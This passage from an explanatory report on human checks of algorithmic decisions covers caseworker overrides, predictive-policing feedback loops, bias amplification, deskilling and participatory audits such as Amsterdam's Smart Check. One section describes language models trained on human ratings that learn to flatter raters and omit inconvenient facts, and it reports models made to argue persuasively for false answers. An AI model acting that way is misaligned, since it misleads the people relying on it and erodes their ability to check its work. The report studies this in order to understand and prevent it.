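Feedback raised the average weight people gave the AI's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments, but it improved predictions much less. Errors fell by about 0.16 standard deviations in one experiment and by about 0.05 in the other, where the change could be due to chance. This seems to be partly because feedback made extreme responses more common. People overshot the AI's prediction in 21% of cases, compared with 8% without feedback, and moved away from it in 7%, compared with 3%. They often turned against the AI just after its advice had made a prediction worse. One bad result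 is weak evidence against an AI that is right four times out of five, so reacting this way makes predictions less accurate.

Feedback and explanations did not reinforce each other, contrary to the pattern in the re-analysis. That may be because the explanations were bar charts of the facts that had influenced the AI, which gave participants little to check.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested feedback in conversations with a language model. In the experiment that randomised it, 420 students answered reasoning questions and then got advice on five of them, either by chatting with the model or as a one-line hint. For the first four questions, the researchers had the model argue either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. On the fifth, it always argued for a wrong answer, and always on a question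 that the student had answered correctly with great confidence. These are the shares of students in the chat groups who gave up their right answer:

| | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Told the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Not told | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the right answers became much harder for a bad adviser to mislead. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference, even though the students had initially been very sure of their own answers. In another experiment, students felt unsure about the last question, and 61% still followed a model they had just seen fail four times.

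The results in the left-hand column are less reassuring. Students who knew about the model's good record found its fifth, false answer more persuasive. They learned from feedback how far to trust the model in general, but not how to recognise when it was wrong. In signal detection terms, the feedback moved their threshold but probably did little to improve their sensitivity. A caseworker who hears only that 95% of the software's flags last month were correct will overturn fewer flags, including fewer of the wrong ones. She would learn more from seeing the files she misjudged, along with the payslip or tenancy agreement that settled each one.

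The office must also avoid reporting only one kind of mistake. The caseworker in the signal detection example left 186 wrong flags standing and overturned 124 right ones. If a third of the 186 claimants complain, she hears about 62 payments she should have released but none of the 124 she should have held. She might reasonably respond by overturning more flags, which could be the wrong change. Investigating a random sample of all her decisions would show both kinds of error.

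### From an override to a retrained model

A correction can help later claimants as well if developers use it to improve the model. A careful office would go through these steps:

1. It logs the override with the model's version, the output, the documents the caseworker saw and her reason.
2. A second person decides the claim from the documents, without seeing the score or the first decision. That person also checks a random sample of the flags the caseworker accepted.
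3. Developers retrain the model on the checked labels.
4. They test the old and new versions on investigated claims that neither version has seen, with separate error rates for each group of claimants.
5. The office releases the new version only if it does better, and keeps the old one in case it has to go back.

The second step is the expensive one, so an office may be tempted to skip it and treat every override as the truth. Here is what the caseworker's decisions on the original 1,000 flags would then teach the model:

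| | Really eligible | Really ineligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She cleared the claim | 414 | 124 | 538 |
| She left the flag standing | 186 | 276 | 462 |

Her decisions are wrong as labels for 310 of 1,000 claims. Checking only her overrides would correct 124 of these and miss the other 186, which look like agreement with the model. Training only on her overrides would be worse, because all 538 have the same label, "eligible", and the model would mainly learn to flag fewer claims.

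Her decisions are no better for testing a new model, because a model that copied her perfectly would score 100% against her decisions but 69% against the facts. If she clears eligible younger claimants more readily than eligible older ones, as in the earlier example of selective adherence, the copy will do the same for every caseworker in the country.

#### Noisy labels enlarge a small bias

A model can also end up more biased than the people who labelled its data. In Glickman and Sharot (2024), *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 50 people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and on two artificial sets of labels with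 the same three-point lean:

| Labels used for training | Labels that were right | Lean towards "sad" in the labels | Lean in the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's judgments | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random labels | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The random labels show why this happens. If 53 labels in 100 are "sad" and nothing in the pictures predicts which, a model can't do better on average than matching those 53, so it answers "sad" every time. The less a model can learn from the cases, the more it gains by favoring the more common label. The caseworker's unchecked labels are right 69% of the time, which is uncomfortably close to the middle row.

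### When reviewers' criteria shift

Checking labels assumes that the office knows what a correct label is. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people often work this out only while grading. They watched nine developers who use language models professionally build automatic tests for a model's output. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them. Participants marked some of its answers as good or bad, and software selected tests that agreed with those marks.

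Participants' criteria changed as they graded answers, which the researchers call "criteria drift". Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing a kind of bad answer they had not expected. Participants also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model included other items, they wanted to accept answers in which most of the items were proper nouns. One participant twice marked as bad an answer they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier marks.

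Some changes in reviewers' criteria come from learning, because nobody can write a rule for a problem they haven't imagined. A caseworker who meets her first claimant with two employers may rightly refine her idea of a duplicate payslip. But the proper-noun criterion moved towards what the model was already doing. If reviewers relax a standard because the system keeps failing to meet it, the system's measured performance improves even though its output hasn't changed.

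Drift in reviewers' standards also makes training labels inconsistent. Suppose caseworkers treat income reported ten days late as undeclared in January but accept it by March. A model trained on both months gets opposite labels for identical claims. If it applies the March standard, those decisions will be scored as errors on a test set from January. The office can limit the damage by dating each version of its criteria, having someone with authority approve changes, and relabelling a fixed set of old claims whenever the criteria change.

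The study was small, and participants had at most 40 minutes with a task that was not their own. Their criteria might have shifted less on work they knew well. Still, the participants were experienced, and one said of a criterion, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The difficulty they ran into does not depend on the software they used.

### Models that learn to please the rater

Developers of language models rely heavily on human ratings. In a common method, people compare two answers and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This training rewards answers that raters approve of, so it favors true answers only to the extent that raters can recognize them.

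People who rate a model's answers often cannot tell whether they are true. When Jones and colleagues had a model argue about questions on which students felt unsure, it persuaded them 82% of the time when its answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who were similarly unsure would reward false answers about as often as true ones. Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with changing someone's mind. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*, which found that flattering answers are common in leading models and increase users' trust in a model and preference for it. This would be expected if training on ratings encourages flattery, but it does not prove that the training is the cause.

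Suppose a language model summarizes each benefits file and caseworkers rate the summaries. A summary that mentions a second address means another phone call, so a busy caseworker may rate it lower than a short one that confirms what she already thought. After retraining on the ratings, the model leaves out such details more often. The ratings go up, but the caseworker loses a source of evidence that might have changed her mind. To avoid this, the office could have someone fully investigate a sample of claims and then rate the summaries of those claims, giving most weight to what they omit.

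### Two police districts

When a model's decisions determine which data it learns from, it may learn something false even if every label is correct. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this with a deliberately simple example. An officer visits one of two districts each day, with a 10% chance of discovering a crime in district A and an 11% chance in district B. Software chooses the district at random, with probability proportional to the number of crimes on record there. Each crime the officer discovers is added to the record.

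The researchers' goal is for each district to get police in proportion to its crime, which would give B 11 visits out of every 21, or 52.4%. But the officer finds crimes only where the software sends the officer, so the new records reflect both the crime and the visits:

| Visits that go to B | New records that come from B |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 81.5% |
| 90% | 90.8% |

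B's share of new records is always a little higher than its share of visits. The new records raise its share of visits, which raises its share of records again. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run B gets all the visits, although A has nearly as much crime. Even if the two districts have the same crime rate, the visits settle at a random split that depends on the starting records and early luck. With one record each at the start, every split is equally likely.

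The shift toward B can be very slow. Without chance variation, the total record would have to grow about seventyfold from an equal start before B got even 60% of the visits. The shift is faster if the software discards old records. If it used only the last 180 days, the ratio of B's visits to A's would grow by 10% with each new window, and B would get 90% of the visits after about 11 years. But an officer would find only about 19 crimes in 180 days, so chance could lock all visits into one district much sooner, possibly the safer one.

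Recorded crime can also differ greatly from actual crime from the start. The researchers used data from Oakland, California, that Lum and Isaac had assembled for an earlier study of drug crime. One district had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7, although estimated daily drug use, based on health surveys, was only about one and a half times as high in the first. When the simulation counted only crimes that police discovered, it ended up sending every patrol to the first district, even though that district's fair share was 61%.

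Crimes that residents report don't depend on where the officer goes, so they weaken the loop. If reports in the two-district example were accurate and counted as much as discoveries, B's long-run share would be 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. The error grows when crime rates differ more, which is when the software is supposed to be most useful. Reports may also be far from accurate, since people who distrust the police are less likely to call the police.

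### Breaking the loop

Ensign and colleagues propose to correct the records before the software uses them. Suppose the officer spends 900 days in B and 100 in A, and finds 99 crimes in B and 10 in A. Each count is divided by that district's share of the visits:

B: 99 / 0.9 = 110
A: 10 / 0.1 = 100

B's share is now 110 out of 210, the correct 52.4%. The researchers get the same result on average by discarding records at random. The software keeps a crime found in B with a probability of 10%, the share of visits that went to A, and one found in A with a probability of 90%. The researchers also applied this filter to a version of PredPol, a commercial policing product, without changing the software. In simulations of a year's policing, PredPol's forecasts had varied wildly from run to run. With the filter, they stayed around the correct share, though they were still noisy.

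Reweighting fails for a district that nobody visits, because there are no records to weight. It is also unreliable for a district that gets few visits, since each of A's ten crimes counts ten times and chance could easily have produced 7 or 13. Sending the officer to a randomly chosen district on some days keeps records arriving from both.

A benefits office can use the same two remedies. Suppose it investigates all 1,000 flagged claims and a random 900 of the 9,000 others, and finds 400 ineligible claims in the first group and 10 in the second. Without weighting, only 2.4% of the ineligible claims in the data are ones the old model missed, so a new model trained on the data would put little emphasis on detecting them. But each claim in the random sample represents ten unflagged claims, so the office can give it a weight of ten. The 10 ineligible claims then count as 100 out of 500, which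 is the true share of 20%.

Neither remedy helps if the labels are biased. Officers in one district may record minor offences that officers in another ignore, and reweighting would preserve that difference. Ensign and colleagues assume that police discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, and acknowledge that their solution might not work otherwise. The selective labels problem in bail is harder to solve, because a court cannot release dangerous defendants at random.

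### Bias that grows between people and AI

Models can also change the people who check them. Glickman and Sharot trained the classifier that answered "sad" 65% of the time, then showed its answers to new participants. They began without a bias, answering "sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more groups of faces. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could change theirs. They did so in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed.

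More importantly, the share of "sad" among the answers participants gave before seeing the AI's rose over the 300 trials, from 51% in the first block to 61% in the last. There was no such increase when other people took the AI's place. People trained on the original answers did not exaggerate the bias as the classifier had, so the next group had less bias to pick up. Telling participants that the AI was a person weakened the effect, which suggests that their beliefs about AI also played a part. In the researchers' other experiments, an accurate AI improved people's judgments.

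This finding complicates the advice to have reviewers decide before they see the system's output. These participants always answered first, and their first answers still moved towards the AI's. An office that compares its caseworkers' first judgements with the software's might take the growing agreement as confirmation that both were right.

The experiment went round the loop only once, and nobody trained a second classifier on the shifted answers, so it is uncertain whether the bias would keep growing or level off. Unlike someone judging faces in half a second, a caseworker reading payslips can find evidence that she was wrong, which should slow the drift where such documents exist.

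### Skill after a period with AI

Reviewers may also lose the ability to do the work without the system. The best-known evidence is the colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, which Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. According to Sánchez, 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did the study's 1,443 examinations without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced it and the rest in the three months after. The share that found a precancerous growth was 6.0 percentage points lower in the later period (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

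The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex, but without a comparison group they could not rule out a seasonal change or a different mix of patients. They concluded only that continuous exposure "might" reduce detection, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher.

A Norwegian trial has since looked for the same effect and not found it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

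| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more with AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers detected no change in either group's performance from before using AI to afterwards. This trial had no separate comparison group either, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors got no measurable help from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

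Two other publications suggest that doctors may learn from using AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of six doctors and found better results among those who had trained with AI, though six people are too few to separate the effect of the training from differences between the doctors. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the findings of another study, by Okumura and colleagues, a "reassuring signal". Loss of skill after a few months of AI use is a reasonable worry, but the evidence does not yet establish it, and the effects of many years of use are unknown.

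If a benefits caseworker's skill declined, she would be a weaker check on the software. Her corrections would also become noisier training data, and models exaggerate small biases when their training data is noisy. The office could have her decide some files each month with no score on the screen, and include planted errors to measure how many she catches. This would take time because detecting a decline requires many planted errors. With 100 before the software arrived and 100 after, a fall in her hit rate from 69% to 60% could easily be chance. With 400 each time, the same fall would be fairly clear evidence of a decline.

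## Participatory assessment by the people affected

In participatory assessment, the people affected by a system help to choose the criteria, test the system or judge its results. When a benefits office tests its caseworkers by planting errors in their queue, its own staff decide what counts as an error, and claimants might decide differently. For example, if the office holds an eligible claim for three weeks and then pays it in full, its records show a correct decision, but the claimant may have missed a rent payment.

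Organisations also use the word "participation" for weaker arrangements. To tell them apart, it helps to ask who sets the criteria, who sees the evidence, and who can change or stop the system:

| | Who sets the criteria | Who sees the evidence | Who can change or stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Experts | Experts and the office | The office |
| User testing | The developer | The developer | The developer |
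| Consultation | The office | The office, which chooses what to show | The office |
| Participatory assessment | Affected people and the office | Both | Varies from advice to a veto |
| Community control | Affected people | Affected people | Affected people |

Officials and claimants can agree on every fact about two systems and still choose different ones if they weigh errors differently. Suppose a claims office uses a system that wrongly flags 600 eligible claims and misses 100 ineligible ones, and could replace it with a more cautious one that wrongly flags 100 and misses 300. If officials consider a missed claim three times as bad as a wrong flag, the original system has a penalty of 900 and the cautious one 1,000, so they keep the original. If claimants consider a wrong flag twice as bad as a missed claim, the penalties are 1,300 and 500, so they prefer the cautious one.

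Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, distinguish indirect participation, in which designers listen to people and then interpret what they said, from direct participation, in which people's input goes straight into the algorithm.

### A food charity's allocation rule

Lee and colleagues tried direct participation with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and canteens offer it surplus food, its dispatchers choose an organisation to receive each donation, and volunteers drive the food there. A fifth of the organisations received 70% of the donations, partly because dispatchers tended to think of the ones they had chosen recently. The charity wanted an algorithm to spread donations more fairly without making volunteers drive too far, but nobody can calculate how many extra miles a fairer distribution is worth.

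The project began with 23 participants from the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors, and took a year:

1. Participants chose between pairs of imaginary organisations that differed in travel time, local poverty, weeks since the last donation and other facts. Each person answered 40 to 50 such questions.
2. Software fitted a model to each person's choices.
3. Fifteen people also wrote a scoring rule by hand, then chose whichever of their two models represented them better.
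4. For each new donation, everyone's model ranks all the organisations that could take it, and the software combines the rankings in a vote.
5. A dispatcher sees the top twelve and makes the final choice.

Each fitted model is a weighted sum. With poverty and travel time on scales from 0 to 1, one volunteer's model might be

score = 1.5 × poverty − 1 × travel time.

A nearby pantry with poverty of 0.3 and travel time of 0.2 would score 0.25. A more distant one with poverty of 0.9 and travel time of 0.6 would score 0.75, so this volunteer's model would rank it higher.

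The fitted models correctly predicted an average of 83% of people's answers to 50 new questions, and the handwritten rules predicted 78%. Ten of the 15 participants chose their fitted model. A director of a shelter and food pantry chose his handwritten rule even though it predicted his answers less well (76% against 90%), because he thought a policy should follow principles rather than reactions to individual cases. A staff member found that comparing pairs made her think about daily logistics and favour short journeys, while writing a rule led her to favour poor areas. The values the researchers recorded therefore depended partly on how they asked.

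### A vote by Borda count

The Borda count, a voting method, combines the models' rankings by giving each option points for its place. If there are *m* options, the one in place *k* gets *m* − *k* points. With three options, first place gets two points, second gets one and third gets none.

Nearly all participants thought that some groups should have more influence than others. On average they gave the staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Here is an invented vote on one donation, in which everyone in a group agrees:

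| Group and votes | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (46) | Nearby pantry | Shelter | Distant pantry |
| Recipient organisations (24) | Distant pantry | Shelter | Nearby pantry |
| Volunteers (19) | Shelter | Distant pantry | Nearby pantry |
| Donors (11) | Shelter | Nearby pantry | Distant pantry |

Shelter: 46 × 1 + 24 × 1 + 19 × 2 + 11 × 2 = 130
Nearby pantry: 46 × 2 + 11 × 1 = 103
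Distant pantry: 24 × 2 + 19 × 1 = 67

The shelter wins, although the nearby pantry gets the most first-place votes. The Borda count favours options that nobody ranks last, so the staff cannot impose their first choice even with 46% of the votes.

*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues that adding up individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm, because voters can only rank the options they get. For example, none of the models could vote for a refrigerated van or for having people do the matching.

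### The effects on allocation and on trust

The researchers ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had already allocated:

| | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index) | 68 | 42 |
| Donations to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

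A Gini index of 0 means that every organisation gets the same number of donations, and 100 means that one organisation gets them all. The algorithm spread donations more evenly and sent more of them to poor areas, over slightly shorter distances. But this was a simulation in which volunteers couldn't decline trips or organisations refuse food.

The comparison also provides little evidence about the effect of participation. Choosing organisations at random would have produced a Gini index of 32, so much of the improvement may come from no longer relying on dispatchers' memories. The gain for poor areas does reflect the weights people chose, because random choice would not have favoured those areas. However, the researchers did not test an algorithm designed by staff alone, which might have done almost as well, since all the participants' models took both distance and need into account.

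In interviews, participants said that including several groups made the algorithm seem fairer and increased their trust in it and in the charity. One volunteer's trust in the charity fell when she saw how little weight the staff gave to poverty and access to food, though she still considered the algorithm fair. The interviewers belonged to the team that had built the system, and eight people had dropped out by then, so these opinions are probably somewhat too favorable. A more solid benefit is that the staff, who had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, learned from the volunteers' models that many did not.

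The people who eat the food did not take part. The researchers reasoned that these people knew little about how the food arrived, and the charity had no contact details for them, so employees of the recipient organisations represented their interests.

### Impact assessments with affected groups

People can start an impact assessment before an algorithm exists, to consider whether an organisation should build one. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) describes such an assessment in San José, California. In July 2023 the city council asked staff to test whether software could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. The city drove a vehicle with cameras through one district, and companies used the pictures to train software to recognise potholes and blocked bicycle lanes, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in.

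The research institute Data & Society organised discussions with community groups, where many residents asked whether the city would offer housing to people whose tents the software found, or penalise them. A test of accuracy could not have answered this. If the city meant to penalise people, software that found more tents would have harmed more of them.

The city later dropped tents and lived-in vehicles from the project and concentrated on road safety, which residents had named as a priority. But it did so after a front-page article in The Guardian caused public anger. Young and Kneese believe that the article, which raised many of the same concerns as the assessment, did more to get the city to respond. The assessment may still have given officials an alternative.

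Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026) sets out a procedure for other cities. Staff identify community organisations, hold a 90-minute introduction to AI, discuss the proposed system with each group for about an hour, and publish a report. The toolkit recommends starting while officials are still defining the problem, and budgeting for interpreters, childcare, gift cards for participants and payments to the organisations. The procedure does not measure the system's effects.

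In two other pilots, participants worried that a chatbot for survivors of gender-based violence could retraumatise its users, and that people could become dependent on wellness chatbots. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* concludes that technical audits alone would have missed such risks. This is plausible because the risks concern how a system affects people's lives rather than how often it makes errors. However, an expert who had worked with survivors might well have identified the risk of retraumatisation.

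### Audits by ordinary users

After a system is released, users may find faults that nobody was looking for. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, collected 15 cases in which people noticed and investigated a system's harmful behaviour during normal use.

In 2020 a Twitter user posted a picture of himself beside a Black colleague, and the site's automatically cropped preview showed only him. He flipped the picture and got the same result. Others then posted tall images with the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that his red tie was the reason, so a user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Thousands of people joined in, proposing explanations and changing one thing at a time to test them. Twitter said it had checked the software for bias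 before using it. After the users' tests, it announced plans to rely less on the software and give people more control over cropping.

Shen and colleagues also mention a team that spent months removing racial and gender bias from its image-captioning software. The team learned only after release that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as churches.

Numbers explain part of the users' advantage. If a fault affects one person in a hundred, a panel of 15 has only a 14% chance of including anyone affected:

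1 − 0.99¹⁵ = 14%.

Among 500 users, the chance is over 99%. But an affected person must also recognise the fault and convince others. Business owners on Yelp, a review site, suspected the site of hiding good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. Their campaign attracted wide publicity and many lawsuits, but they never proved the bias. Users of Booking.com found a distortion in its scoring, which produced 2.5 out of 10 when a guest gave a hotel the lowest mark for everything. The finding got little attention, perhaps because the site gave reviewers no way to talk to each other, but the company eventually changed its scoring. Shen and colleagues found their cases through the news and social media, so they would have missed audits that attracted no notice.

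#### Relabelling data with IndieLabel

A single user normally sees too few of a system's outputs to tell a pattern from an accident. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents IndieLabel, a tool built to address this problem. The researchers applied it to Perspective API, software that many websites use to score how offensive a comment is.

An auditor first rates about 20 comments, including several near the border between acceptable and offensive. The tool compares these ratings with those of the people who labelled the software's training data and predicts how the auditor would rate the remaining comments. It then shows where these predictions differ from Perspective's scores. The auditor picks a topic, examines the disagreements and writes a report for the developers, all in about half an hour, according to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022).

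Seventeen people without technical training audited Perspective and found problems that experts had already reported, as well as some that experts had largely overlooked. Perspective was too lenient with veiled hate and too strict with slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. The auditors sometimes disagreed: some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when it was used as an insult, while others objected to any use of it. Someone in charge still has to decide which standard to apply, as with the statistics tutors.

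#### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) supports the claim that users raise different questions. People who examined search rankings in the study asked who benefits, who is left out and who bears the burden. But they were less able to find faults in a newer ranking model once it had performed well and they had come to trust it, much like the reviewers described earlier.

*Queering the Audits* (2026) had queer participants look for harms in four scenarios based on AI systems. The paper states that it did not compare this approach with a conventional audit, so it cannot show that the approach finds harms a technical audit would miss. The participants also had backgrounds in AI, which makes it harder to separate the value of their personal experience from that of their expertise.

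Generative AI is also harder for users to audit than a cropping tool. According to *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), no fixed group can cover everything someone might type into such a system, and auditors have the burden of inventing harmful material themselves. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) adds that existing audits can miss harms that develop from how each person uses a personalised tool.

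Anyone could test Twitter's system by uploading another picture, but a benefits claimant cannot submit invented claims to see which ones the system flags. The benefits office would have to provide a test version in which claimants could change one fact at a time.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Caseworkers had been making this choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so even an investigation that clears someone can be distressing. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, describes how the city tried to avoid repeating earlier Dutch scandals. It chose a type of model that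 people can inspect, left out gender and nationality, tested for bias and asked for outside advice.

#### What the claimants' council objected to

In autumn 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, 15 people who included benefit recipients and advocates. Their comments led the city to use fewer facts about applicants and to drop age. But the council still opposed the project after two more meetings, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that the method was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. After that, the council stopped taking part in the project.

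Paul de Koning, who managed the later pilot, thought that the council would never have approved the project because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. That does not adequately answer the objection, because whether a 3% fraud rate justifies scoring every applicant is a question of proportion that does not depend on the model's accuracy. The city's other advisers, including its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, approved the project, and the city continued with it.

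#### What the bias tests showed

The first bias test came in May 2022, after the council had left. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
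| Wrongly flagged, out of those with sound applications | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the last, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The figures imply that investigators had judged about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the others to deserve investigation. When those shares differ, a model generally cannot make all four measures equal for both groups. The shares may reflect investigators' prejudices, since the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

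Someone therefore had to choose a measure, and the city chose the second to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The choice was defensible, and affected people could have helped make it without technical training.

To correct the bias, developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that deserved investigation, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and among sound applications they did the reverse. The two groups then had almost the same share of wrong flags, but the gap in wrong flags grew for full-time parents. In its register entry, the City of Amsterdam said that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better than staff at finding applications worth investigating.

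#### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model was meant to reduce the number of people investigated, but it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at selecting whom to investigate. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than others.

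The model flagged too many people because more than half of the cases in its training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed this, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

Chance may explain part of the difference. If the model flagged 10% of the applicants, half of them wrongly, and equal numbers of women and men applied, then wrong flags on 44 women and 36 men would produce the 22% difference. A fair coin tossed 80 times often gives a split at least that uneven. The real number of wrong flags may have been higher, but the pilot was probably too small to establish or rule out a moderate bias.

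Published accounts also disagree about the pilot's dates and design. Pulitzer Center says the pilot started in March and that a person reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August and that the model replaced caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two.

The project team wanted another year or so to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. He later explained that he would have found a biased model very hard to justify. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

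The outcome partly supports the Participation Council's position. Council member Anke van der Vliet said the risk of discrimination was among its reasons for objecting, and the pilot showed that this concern was justified. But the council's main argument would have applied equally to a model that passed every test, and the city never answered it. Stopping the pilot also returned applicants to caseworkers who, according to the city's analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Van der Vliet replied that the council had always said the old process was discriminatory.

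### Objections to participation

#### Unpaid work

Assessment takes participants' time, but the organisation usually gains most from it. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned in 2020 of "participation-washing" and of projects that extract work from communities. In *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) interviewed 18 people whose job is to turn participants' labour into material for machine learning, and found that much of the messy context is hard to include. A claimant may therefore give up an afternoon to explain her circumstances and have them recorded in the model only as a number.

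Paying participants helps, though the $10 an hour at the food charity was modest. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people also tire of repeated consultations that change nothing. Participation can instead serve the participants' own purposes. *Power to the People? Opportunities and Challenges for Participatory AI* (Birhane and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Turkopticon, which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform use to assess employers and support each other.

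#### Unrepresentative panels

People with free time and confidence are the most likely to volunteer. All but one of the food charity's participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a survey had a degree. *When no one shows up (at first)* (2025) describes workshops on fairness in AI that attracted 14 practitioners, but the young people the workshops were meant to include attended unpredictably.

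A randomly selected panel can still miss small groups. If 5% of claimants are self-employed, a random panel of 15 has a 46% chance of including none of them. An office that wants to find problems should recruit deliberately from groups with unusual circumstances. A panel chosen this way can show that a problem exists, but the office needs a survey or a random sample of claims to find out how common it is.

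#### Decisions already made

A panel can make a project look legitimate even if its advice has little effect. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" on Smart Check. The council did improve the model, but it had also asked the city to abandon Smart Check. Data & Society warns that an impact assessment may become symbolic unless outside pressure or a rule obliges the organisation to act.

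Birhane and colleagues note that declining to take part can be a form of participation. On that view, the council's withdrawal was a finding about the project, not a gap in the consultation. In 2023, Fernando Delgado and colleagues proposed judging participatory projects by how much real say they give people. This would at least stop an organisation from describing three meetings as shared control. An office could go further by publishing in advance which findings would make it stop and who would decide whether those findings had been made.

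#### Systems with millions of users

A food charity could have a model for each of twenty-three people, but a social network or a national tax authority cannot hold a workshop for everyone it affects, and those people also disagree more. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) observes that research on user audits has consisted mainly of small case studies, and proposes collecting individual reports and combining them to find patterns. This approach makes use of the large number of people affected, but it depends on them noticing harms and reporting them.

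Participatory assessment is easier to run at a large scale when the contested question is narrow. A national benefits agency could ask panels in several regions how long it may reasonably hold a payment, and apply the answer everywhere. When harms depend on local culture, *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a project with educators in Hawai'i, instead supports designing auditing tools for one community at a time.

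### Better outcomes or more acceptance

These projects provide good evidence that affected people find problems and can change a design, but much weaker evidence that people end up better off. For example, the two accounts of Smart Check do not report whether removing age reduced wrongful investigations, and the food charity's gains came from a simulation.

Acceptance is easier to measure, and it sometimes contributes to the outcome. A food charity needs volunteers willing to drive, so it may deliver more food with an algorithm they trust than with a slightly better one they resent. But benefit claimants cannot take their claim to another office. Their trust does not correct a wrong decision, and it could do harm if it made them less likely to challenge one.

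*The Right to AI* proposes comparing participatory systems with non-participatory ones. A benefits office could do this at moderate cost by having staff and a claimants' panel each set up a version of its system, separately choosing the facts it may use, the threshold and the longest acceptable delay. The office would then assign new claims to the two versions at random, investigate a random sample from each, and count wrongful delays, missed claims and days without payment. Both groups should state beforehand how they would weigh these results, because otherwise each could claim that its own version did better.

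## Appeals, audits and institutional approval

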